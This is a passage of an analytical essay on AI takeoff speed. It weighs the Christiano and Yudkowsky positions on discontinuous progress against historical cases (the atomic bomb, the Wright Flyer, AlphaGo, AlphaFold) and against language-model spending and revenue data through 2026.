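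Szilard had more success in 1940. He and Enrico Fermi had found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for slowing them down in a reactor. Szilard pressed Fermi to withhold the result, and American physicists soon agreed to send papers on fission to a committee before publishing them. German physicists measured graphite that contained impurities, judged it unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water from Norway. They never achieved a chain reaction. The missing American measurement was probably only one of several reasons for their failure, but it shows how keeping a single technical result secret can lead a competent rival to choose a worse method.

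In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, wrote to Stalin that physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission in American and British journals, which he took as a sign that they were working on a bomb. Soviet agents had already obtained British documents on the subject, and in early 1943 the Soviet government set up a laboratory under Igor Kurchatov.

On December 2, 1942, under the stands of a disused football field in Chicago, Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium. It produced about half a watt. The first government grant for this work, in early 1940, had been $6,000. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, had spent about $2 billion. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) puts that at $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Most of the money paid for plants to make uranium-235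 and plutonium.

The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed details of the design to the Soviets, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. But the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown every government that a bomb would work, and in August 1945 the US government published a general account of how it had made one.

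Wartime secrecy and an enormous industrial effort thus gave the United States a lead of four years, only slightly longer than the Wright brothers' lead. The United States could do far more with its lead, because one bomb could destroy a city, while the Flyer could only carry one man a few hundred feet. Even so, the United States did not gain a decisive strategic advantage. It had only about ten bombs in 1946, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet program.

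In the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, Bensinger used the bomb to question how much we can learn from economics about such cases. He argued that physics meant a bomb needed rare materials, many scientists and huge factories. If physics had allowed one person to build it in secret, as Andrew Wiles worked alone for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, somebody could have done so, however efficient the market for weapons research was.

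### Why 0.999 and 1.001 are so different

The behavior of a pile depends on its multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. If a pile starts with N neutrons and receives no more from outside, then

neutrons after n generations = N × kⁿ

Starting from a million neutrons, two piles that differ in k by only 0.002 soon behave in completely different ways:

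| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368,000 | 2.7 million |
| 5,000 | 6,700 | 148 million |
| 10,000 | 45 | 22 billion |

Fermi's pile reached a k of about 1.0006, and its output doubled roughly every two minutes. At that rate, it would have gone from half a watt to a billion watts in about an hour, if it could have survived the heat. Fermi's team shut it down by pushing the control rods back in.

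In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used these factors to answer the claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. As with slightly worse systems in general, he accepted that the mediocre version would come first but not that a delay would follow, because a small change in a feedback loop can turn a process that dies out into one that grows without limit.

However, a pile below the threshold still gives warning. If an outside source adds S neutrons in every generation, the total settles at

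S / (1 − k)

The neutron level is twice the source at k = 0.5, ten times at 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as the pile grew and extrapolated to predict almost exactly which layer of graphite and uranium would make it critical. Almost no one outside the project had any warning of the jump.

In AI research, people act as the outside source, because they keep making improvements whether or not AI helps. Christiano expected a stage at which AI doubles the whole field's rate of progress, which in this analogy is k = 0.5. That stage would be easy to notice and would come well before the threshold, but how long before depends on how fast k rises, which the formula doesn't show.

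The arithmetic doesn't determine how far ahead the winner will be either. Suppose two projects each raise k by 0.001 a week. When the leader reaches 1.001, a follower two weeks behind is at 0.999. Competition doesn't make the jump smaller, since each project goes through it in turn, but it limits the leader's time alone above the threshold to two weeks. If output above the threshold doubles once a year, two weeks put the leader about 3% ahead. If it doubles every two minutes, the leader has time for about 10,000 doublings and will reach whatever physical limit applies long before the follower crosses the threshold.

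### How the two inventions score

Neither invention had all three of the conditions that gradualists expect to hold for AI.

| Condition | Powered flight up to 1903 | Fission from 1939 to 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Known path | Only in part. Many people expected airplanes, but few saw that control and accurate wing data were the key. | Mostly. Physicists in several countries saw the possibility in 1939, though the Germans misjudged graphite. |
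| Competition | Thin. A few inventors worked with little money and little overlap. | Thin at the front. Several governments had projects, but only one could spend $2 billion on a bomb during the war. |
| Profitable along the way | No. The Wrights sold nothing for more than four years after their first flight. | No. Governments paid for everything, and a bomb that was nearly finished had no use. |

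Christiano can therefore accept both cases. He predicts smooth progress where many people are working on something valuable, and neither case had many well-funded projects close to the goal. But the cases are evidence against assuming that these conditions will hold. Fission is closer to a counterexample, because its importance was obvious to experts and the conditions still failed. The physics was too new for a profitable industry to have developed, and wartime governments had no reason to wait for one.

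The two cases failed to meet much the same conditions, but their effects were very different. Christiano had asked for precedents in which a prototype went straight from doing nothing to having a large impact. The first atomic bomb, itself a prototype, is one, but the Flyer performed too poorly to count. Having few competitors and no profits along the way therefore makes a surprise possible, but how much the surprise matters depends on what the first working version can do.

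### How common such jumps are

Yudkowsky picked these examples to support an argument, so they can't show how often technology jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the largest attempt to find out. The team collected suggestions of sudden progress, found measures with historical data, and expressed each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

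The team called a jump large if it equalled at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. Among 38 trends, they found ten events that produced large, robust jumps. Twelve of the trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. But the team searched where they expected to find jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. They also warn that the data probably contain many small errors.

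Nuclear weapons are on the list of ten. Grace reports that over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The possible reasons she suggests include a newly discovered source of energy, a sharp rise in spending and the need for a critical mass. She also suggests that scientists may have understood the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, which left no time for a field to build up gradually. However, the team found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were more cost-effective than ordinary explosives.

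The Wright Flyer is not on the list, partly because the study's airspeed records begin with it. From 1903 to 1976 those records contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. But the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is on the list. Grace's explanation is that airplanes got steadily faster for years before they had the range to cross the ocean, so that improvement appeared in the transatlantic record all at once. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. When airplanes could finally fly about 1,600 miles nonstop, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

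Thresholds like this are a problem for the claim that a slightly worse system is almost as useful, because an airplane with 90% of the necessary range cannot cross an ocean. They are less of a problem for the claim that people can see a jump coming. Anyone following the speed and range of airplanes could have predicted this jump, and Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missiles.

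Many of the other jumps were in features that nobody had been trying very hard to improve for their own sake. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, against a previous known record of about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its purpose was mainly psychological. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. AI Impacts counted an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years per trend in the 16 trends that tracked only a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and 0.7 per trend in the other 22. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and none of those had a large jump.

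This pattern favors the gradualists, since AI developers are trying to make their systems useful. But six trends is a very small sample, and Grace lists it as an open question whether jumps become rarer when people work harder to improve the thing being measured. The study therefore doesn't test the most important part of Christiano's argument.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for sudden progress. After reading about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which gives the rate of 24%. Aviation was among them, because he considered the Wrights' progress unusually rapid.

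The list is less biased than AI Impacts' selection, but the judgments are looser. Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia entries and his own opinion, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. With only 50 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 14% to 37%. He guessed that a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the rate to 8%. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and had confirmed three. If the same proportion of all 12 were confirmed, the total would be about five, or 10% of the list.

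All of these rates include jumps at any point in a technology's history. Among technologies that had a big jump, Sempere found that it came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. For those technologies alone, that is a chance of about 1% a year. Researchers dispute whether the figures apply to AI. Even if they do, a 24% chance of a big jump at some point could still mean a much smaller chance of one just as AI reaches human level.

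## AlphaGo and AlphaFold

The technologies in these surveys are mostly machines, materials and weapons. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built two AI systems that are closer comparisons for AI takeoff. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Both times, DeepMind was a rich laboratory entering a field of small teams, and it was soon years ahead of them.

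### Go programs before and after DeepMind

A weaker Go player may start with extra stones on the board, so players use stones as a unit of strength. One stone is worth roughly one amateur rank, or dan. According to AI Impacts, Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though not evenly. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* looks at a competition between the best programs and strong teenagers. In one year the head start a program needed fell from 17 stones to 13, and in another three years it didn't fall at all.

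Most other leading Go programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, were the work of one or two programmers, and most of the rest came from university groups. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) counts 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo's team. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

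Earlier Go programs chose moves by playing out thousands of partly random games from the current position and seeing who tended to win. AlphaGo kept this search but added two neural networks. The policy network learned to suggest promising moves from 30 million positions in human games. The value network learned to estimate who was winning from games the program played against itself. Training the value network took one week on 50 graphics chips (GPUs).

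Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, compared AlphaGo with its rivals on the Elo scale, where a rating gap of d points gives

stronger player's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 230 points gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning, and is worth about one amateur dan. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that later versions improved even faster. The last column of the table converts each version's lead over Crazy Stone into years of progress at 200 points a year, which Christiano took as the earlier rate.

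| Program | Date | Elo rating | Main hardware | Lead in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | 32 ordinary processors | – |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2015 | 2,890 | 8 GPUs | 5 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | 6 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 of Google's own AI chips | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 of Google's chips | 15 |
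| AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 of Google's chips | 16 |

In a conversation with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano estimated how far ahead of schedule AlphaGo Zero was. His first estimate was about five years. He then noted that it was some 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead. At least two of those years came from better hardware, and he thought that testing a program against related programs exaggerates gaps at the top of the scale. His final guess was about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". That may still be too low, because the rating he used for 2012 is close to DeepMind's figure for the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. Counting from 2015 would put AlphaGo Zero 14 years ahead before any deductions.

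Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they made progress look steady. Christiano answered that the graph he relied on predated AlphaGo, and that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo. A more serious problem is that the server where Go programs played each other was closed from 2012 to 2015 (Yamashita, 2020, *CGOS max rating graph*), so the trend is least certain just before AlphaGo's jump.

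### Hardware, ideas and warning signs

Brundage thought that much of the first jump came from hardware. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, only about 250 points above Crazy Stone. The version that played Fan Hui had a much larger lead over Crazy Stone, and nearly four-fifths of that lead came from adding more chips. Brundage argued that a fair trend line should allow for DeepMind's extra hardware, data and staff, and that it wasn't obvious AlphaGo had departed from that line.

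But the additional chips were useful because of AlphaGo's neural networks, and Crazy Stone couldn't have gained the same improvement from more hardware. DeepMind had run each rival on the best hardware it supported, and Crazy Stone didn't use GPUs at all. Grace's data suggest that doubling an older program's computing power added around 100 points, and less with each doubling. Even if every doubling had added 100 points, Crazy Stone would have needed 12 doublings, or about 4,000 times as much computing power, to make up 1,200 points.

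Some people in the field saw the result coming. In 2011, Yamashita extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was off by only a year. But Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade. Brundage reports that, about a year before the match, game-AI experts broadly agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. One or two researchers at Facebook were already using neural networks for Go, and their program gained two or three ranks in a few months. The general approach was therefore fairly well known, but hardly any well-funded group had pursued it.

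DeepMind later applied almost the same method to chess. In a match published in 2018, its AlphaZero program played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, which implies a lead of about 50 Elo points. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year for four decades, so this lead equaled about one year of progress, compared with ten or more in Go. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the best rated programs from 1984 to 2018, although the rating list it used never included AlphaZero.

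This is what Christiano would expect in a field where people had already done far more work. But the evidence is imperfect, because very strong chess programs draw most of their games, which keeps rating gaps small. Yudkowsky also pointed out that DeepMind was trying to make its chess program simple and general rather than as strong as possible.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested methods of predicting it. Entrants receive the sequence of amino acids, and judges compare the predictions with laboratory results that are not yet public. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within one, two, four and eight ångströms of the right position (an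 ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a score of about 20 is largely random, and above 90 the remaining differences between the prediction and the laboratory result may be errors in the experiment.

On the hardest proteins, the best score rose from about 40 in 2016 to about 58 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered. The blog post *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018) calculates that this rise was 1.8 times the usual gain between contests, while the runner-up made roughly the usual gain. The usual gain was therefore about 10 points, and AlphaFold was a little over a year and a half ahead of the trend.

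In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored about 87 on the hardest proteins, 29 points more than the first AlphaFold had scored two years earlier. At the usual rate of progress, that gain would have taken almost three contests, or nearly six years. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) puts AlphaFold 2's lead over the next team at 25 points, compared with about six for the first AlphaFold in 2018. Even so, the runner-up must have scored in the low sixties, better than the first AlphaFold.

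The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had expected this improvement to take ten years, but he had also noted in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that it might take about four if progress continued at AlphaFold's new rate. As with Go, extending the trend gave a better forecast than an expert's intuition.

AlphaFold 2 was somewhat better than the first version but much more useful. Yudkowsky observed that it was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures, while the first version was not. In 2020, the judges had not finished working out four of the structures in the laboratory, and AlphaFold 2's predictions helped them find the right answers.

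Other groups caught up fairly quickly, with DeepMind's help. In July 2021 DeepMind published its method and code. On the same day a team at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which used ideas from DeepMind's contest presentation and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. By 2022 AlQuraishi's own group had trained an open copy that matched AlphaFold 2, and Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022) describes researchers building on DeepMind's system at that year's contest. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* found that the best scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, probably because predictions were already about as close to experimental results as they could get.

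The same happened in Go. By 2019 KataGo, a project at the trading firm Jane Street, had matched Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero using about a fiftieth of the computing power, according to the firm's *Updates and a New Run*. DeepMind lost these leads within a few years, partly because it explained how it had gained them.

### What a large team can do

Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump in performance to "extremely little investment" in better Go programs beforehand. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a record that individual programmers have been setting, and that even then they amount to a few years of progress. He expected AGI to come from an industry with trillions of dollars of past research behind it, where no newcomer could make a similar jump.

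A simple formula shows why past spending would matter so much. Suppose that a field advances by one step each time its total past spending doubles. If the field has spent S and a newcomer who can build on all of that work spends E, then

steps gained = log₂(1 + E/S)

A newcomer with $150 million gains four steps in a field that has spent $10 million, but only about 0.0002 of a step in a field that has spent $1 trillion. Four steps in the larger field would cost $15 trillion.

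This fits Go better than protein folding. AlQuraishi counted dozens of academic groups in the field, with researchers probably numbering in the low hundreds. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 had 34 authors, and training the system took the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks. DeepMind's team was large compared with any single academic group but not compared with all of them combined, so the formula predicts a modest gain.

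New ideas contributed to the difference. Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* cites a member of another team using AI, who said that DeepMind's 2018 approach was broadly similar to those of the other AI teams. DeepMind tried to extend that approach, stopped making progress and designed a different network. Yudkowsky thought that most of the ingredients had precedents somewhere in AI research, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated. Total spending doesn't measure that kind of skill, and may not help much if it is divided among dozens of small groups.

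When Yudkowsky raised AlphaFold 2 in 2021, Christiano said that he didn't know how many people worked on the problem or what the system was good for, and guessed that its value was fairly small. If he was right, AlphaFold 2 is only weak evidence against his argument, which is about very valuable technologies. But AlQuraishi thought the problem mattered far more to drug companies than to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and he harshly criticized the research groups of Novartis, Merck and Pfizer for letting an outsider beat them. The industry had hundreds of thousands of employees and a clear interest in solving the problem, but had left most of the work to academics.

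### Where a field begins and ends

Yudkowsky concluded from AlphaGo that total spending on a wider field doesn't show how few rivals a project has. Companies were spending billions on "Better Software" when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was trying to build a similar system. He drew the same lesson from the Wright Flyer and the first atomic pile.

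Christiano replied that nobody should have used spending on software to predict progress in Go. He thought Yudkowsky's argument needed the claim that people would not be working on the problem of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is much stronger than the claim that they might be looking in slightly the wrong place. He conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI developed as AlphaZero had, "then it would happen extremely fast".

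Both men can accept that Go was an uncrowded field within a crowded one. They disagree about how narrowly to define the field when judging whether AGI research is crowded. Anyone who chooses the definition after the event can make either theory fit, because a wide enough definition makes every field crowded and a narrow enough one makes every new system the only one of its kind.

One way to choose it in advance is to ask whose work could easily be applied to the problem. By this standard, Go was less isolated than it looked. AlphaGo treated the board as a 19-by-19 image and used a type of neural network that had recently transformed image recognition. Researchers in other fields had made years of progress that few Go programmers had used, and DeepMind applied it to Go all at once. The size of the jump therefore depended both on DeepMind's spending and on how far Go had fallen behind neighboring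 fields.

That makes a repeat less likely for AI as a whole, which has no richer neighboring field to borrow from. A repeat is still possible within AI. A small group with an unusual idea could rent the industry's chips and use its published methods, and so start with most of what the larger companies have. The rest of the industry's spending would then help the group instead of protecting its rivals from surprise.

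Christiano doubted that such an idea could stay neglected. He thought that a technique that helped with general problem-solving would probably also help with the things people were already doing with machine learning, "since it's all the same stuff". Yudkowsky could imagine the decisive system appearing on a "weird outskirt" of a technology that was earning trillions. If Christiano is right, even a weak version of the technique would improve products that companies already sell, so they would have reason to fund it. A slightly better Go program had no such value to a software company, and an approach to AGI could also go unfunded if its early versions were just as hard to sell.

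## Large language models from 2020 to 2026

People were willing to pay for early versions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but companies took a while to find this out. These models learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and since 2020 they have become the main way companies hope to reach AGI. Their history is the closest thing to a direct test of Christiano's argument, because in 2021 he and Yudkowsky discussed what they expected AI to cost and earn.

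### From a published curve to a crowded field

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. When they spent each computing budget in the best way, they found roughly that

loss ∝ (computing power used in training)^(−0.05)

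Ten times the computing power cuts a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) by about 11%, and a thousand times by about 29%. Anyone could now estimate how much better a bigger model would predict text, but they could still only guess what it would be able to do as a result.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Its design was nearly the same as that of GPT-2 from the year before, but it had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), more than 100 times as many. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples. Outsiders estimated that the computing used to train it cost about $5 million.

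Dozens of companies could have afforded that, yet nearly a year passed before anyone else announced a conventional language model of the same size. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver did so in the spring of 2021, and perhaps ten organizations had by the end of that year. The method was public, but few people thought it was worth much.

In a late 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, a former head of research at OpenAI who had made something like an advance prediction of GPT-3. Yudkowsky thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's. But GPT-3 didn't convince Yudkowsky that the same design, made about 1,700 times larger, would match a human.

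From 2020 to 2022, several well-funded developers that believed in scaling wasted computing power in the same way, by training models that were too big on too little text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) had advised spending most of any extra computing power on bigger models, and other developers followed that advice. DeepMind showed the mistake in March 2022 with Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as its earlier Gopher model and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla took about as much computing power to train as Gopher and did better on nearly every test.

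The rush began only after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Customers had been able to pay to use closely related models for months, but ChatGPT was free and easy to talk to, and it had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Microsoft soon invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. Google, Meta and Anthropic, which Amodei had co-founded in 2021, all released competing models by the end of March 2023. By May, a Chinese government institute had counted 79 large language models from Chinese organizations.

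For about two and a half years, scaling was close to a Thielian secret, even though OpenAI had published it. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that rich industries overlook valuable ideas. But the models were still weak when everyone else noticed. Christiano had said in 2021 that the size of a jump depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after the point where it would be a very big deal, and he thought they usually build it somewhat before. Language models followed that pattern. Because OpenAI started early, nobody else had a model as good as GPT-4 for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but GPT-4 was not powerful enough to give OpenAI control of anything.

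### What each side expected in 2021

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in September 2021, Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He was "betting on something more like trillions" by the time AI was close to taking off, and thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. He expected investors to put up the money largely in the hope of future profit. He also expected speculation to push up the value of AI companies, and so much building of chip factories that the price of their inputs would rise sharply.

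Some of Christiano's forecasts were for the nearer term. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Christiano thought it wasn't useful yet, but guessed that its value would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double every year. He also believed that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was selling them for ten times what they cost to make, and he expected competition to reduce this markup.

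Yudkowsky answered that spending and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought the costs of airplanes, medicine and housing were mainly regulatory, so a somewhat cleverer way of making them would earn little. AI could attract such sums only if it generated huge profits that officials failed to block, as Bitcoin had. He made an exception for lightly regulated products, and said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would pick coding tools or AI companions.

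Yudkowsky was less definite about Codex itself. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it, a position that hardly any outcome could contradict. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky couldn't later claim that events had proved him right unless he said in advance what he expected.

### Spending without a leap

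Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the world's AI computing. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), their capital spending, which goes on data centers, chips and other long-lived equipment, exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. That is nearly three times the 2024 level, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026), which implies growth of about 70% a year.

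These totals differ somewhat from what Christiano was forecasting, because they include Amazon's warehouses and leave out researchers' salaries and all other companies' spending. Still, a handful of firms now spend most of a trillion dollars a year, largely on AI, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's word "prohibited".

But although spending has risen very fast, it has not made the single-year leap that Christiano said would move him closer to Yudkowsky's view. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending since they were founded at just over $2 trillion, of which about $1.5 trillion came before 2026. This year's spending is therefore about half the earlier total, compared with ten times the earlier total in Christiano's example.

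### Revenue, profit and hope of profit

Spending shows what investors expect from AI. The results of OpenAI and Anthropic show most clearly what it earns, because the two companies sell little besides AI. The figures below come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). "Adjusted" results leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares.

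| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | about $3.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter of 2026 | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | −109% | 15% |

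The revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Even so, the two companies together now take in about $27 billion a quarter, or a little over $100 billion a year. That is far more than Yudkowsky's picture of blocked profits suggests, but far less than the trillions that Christiano expected eventually.

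OpenAI spends about $2.09 for every dollar it earns, while Anthropic roughly breaks even. By ordinary accounting rules, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that Anthropic blames the loss mainly on computing power it had to buy at short notice, and also on $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

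A much larger figure, Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, has little to do with running the business. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) attributes about $72.4 billion of the loss to revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, mostly because the company had become more valuable. Over the same six months, customers' payments exceeded running costs by $3.93 billion in cash.

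Anthropic's return on its computing spending has also risen. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026, it was earning more than two dollars. This is the mechanism Christiano's argument needs, in which a system well short of AGI pays for itself and helps pay for its successor.

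The next AI systems cost far more than the present ones earn. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of its main computing contracts by value. Its customers have committed to much less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models, and many of them could leave long before Anthropic's payments end.

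Investors are covering the difference. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and another $81.3 billion in November, when it first sold shares to the public. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) calls the sale a record. The market briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). That is about 30 times its annual revenue.

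The path has been profitable only in a loose sense. Current systems earn enough to convince investors that the next ones will be profitable, but not enough to fund them. Christiano had expected this, and it's all his argument strictly needs, since projects that raise money this way still have a working product. But relying on investors makes the path more fragile. If they lost confidence, some of the leader's rivals might go bankrupt, and the survivors, or a newcomer with a different idea, could rent the data centers cheaply.

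Competition also reduces the companies' earnings. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively too. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that when several companies sell similar coding tools, they may earn much less than the tools are worth to users. Low profits are therefore weak evidence that the systems aren't useful, and may instead reflect the crowded market that gradualists expect.

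### Coding tools and chips

On Christiano's schedule, a coding tool earning at most $10 million in 2021 would earn at most $320 million in 2026. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, about eight times that maximum. To grow from $10 million to $2.5 billion in that time, revenue had to double about every six and a half months. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, attributes Anthropic's lead among corporate customers to coding tools.

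Programmers needed no permission to use the tools, so most of the boom fell under Yudkowsky's exception for lightly regulated products. His broader claim, that regulation would keep AI from improving factories, housing or medicine very much, has hardly been tested yet, because so little of the revenue comes from those industries.

It is harder to say whether coding revenue jumped. Christiano and Yudkowsky had considered a bet that Christiano would win if income from Codex rose along a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was "jumpier", but they never settled the terms. Claude Code took about six months from its general release in May 2025 to reach annualized revenue of $1 billion, which is very sudden for one product. But programmers had been paying for GitHub Copilot since 2022, and Cursor, a startup's editor, also reached $1 billion a year in November 2025. Each tool had slightly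 worse predecessors that people found worth buying, so Christiano was wrong about speed much more than about continuity.

Christiano's forecast for Nvidia has been wrong so far. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after paying to make its products, was about 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022. In the last quarter of the year that ended in January 2026, it was 75%. On average, the company went from charging about three times its production costs to charging four times. Before the 2021 exchange, Christiano had moved money from Nvidia into other chip companies and had lost money by doing so, but he said this made him like the bet even more. Between that exchange and the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold, while that of TSMC, which manufactures its chips, rose about two and a half times.

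As he believed, large returns did draw in competitors. Google rents its own chips to Anthropic, and Amazon and AMD sell alternatives. But demand grew faster than the rivals could supply it, and the leader still had an advantage after more than four years of extraordinary profits. A laboratory that reached AGI first might not keep its lead for that long, since software is easier to copy than chips. Even so, this case is evidence against assuming that large enough returns will produce a close competitor.

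### Growth in world output

None of this is visible yet in world output, the measure Christiano chose for takeoff. It grew by a little over 3% in 2025, and in January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast about the same growth for 2026. The two companies' combined revenue is about a thousandth of world output. Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe, though perhaps too late for the growth to be a useful test. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like Christiano's forecast coming true.

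Steady growth is weak evidence for either side, because both expected it at this stage, though for different reasons. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that people would build industries that combined mostly human work with one thing an AI could do, collect the profits and not try anything more ambitious. Ngo argued that as long as people do whatever AI can't, its impact should have few sharp thresholds, because each new ability replaces only one part of a process that already works.

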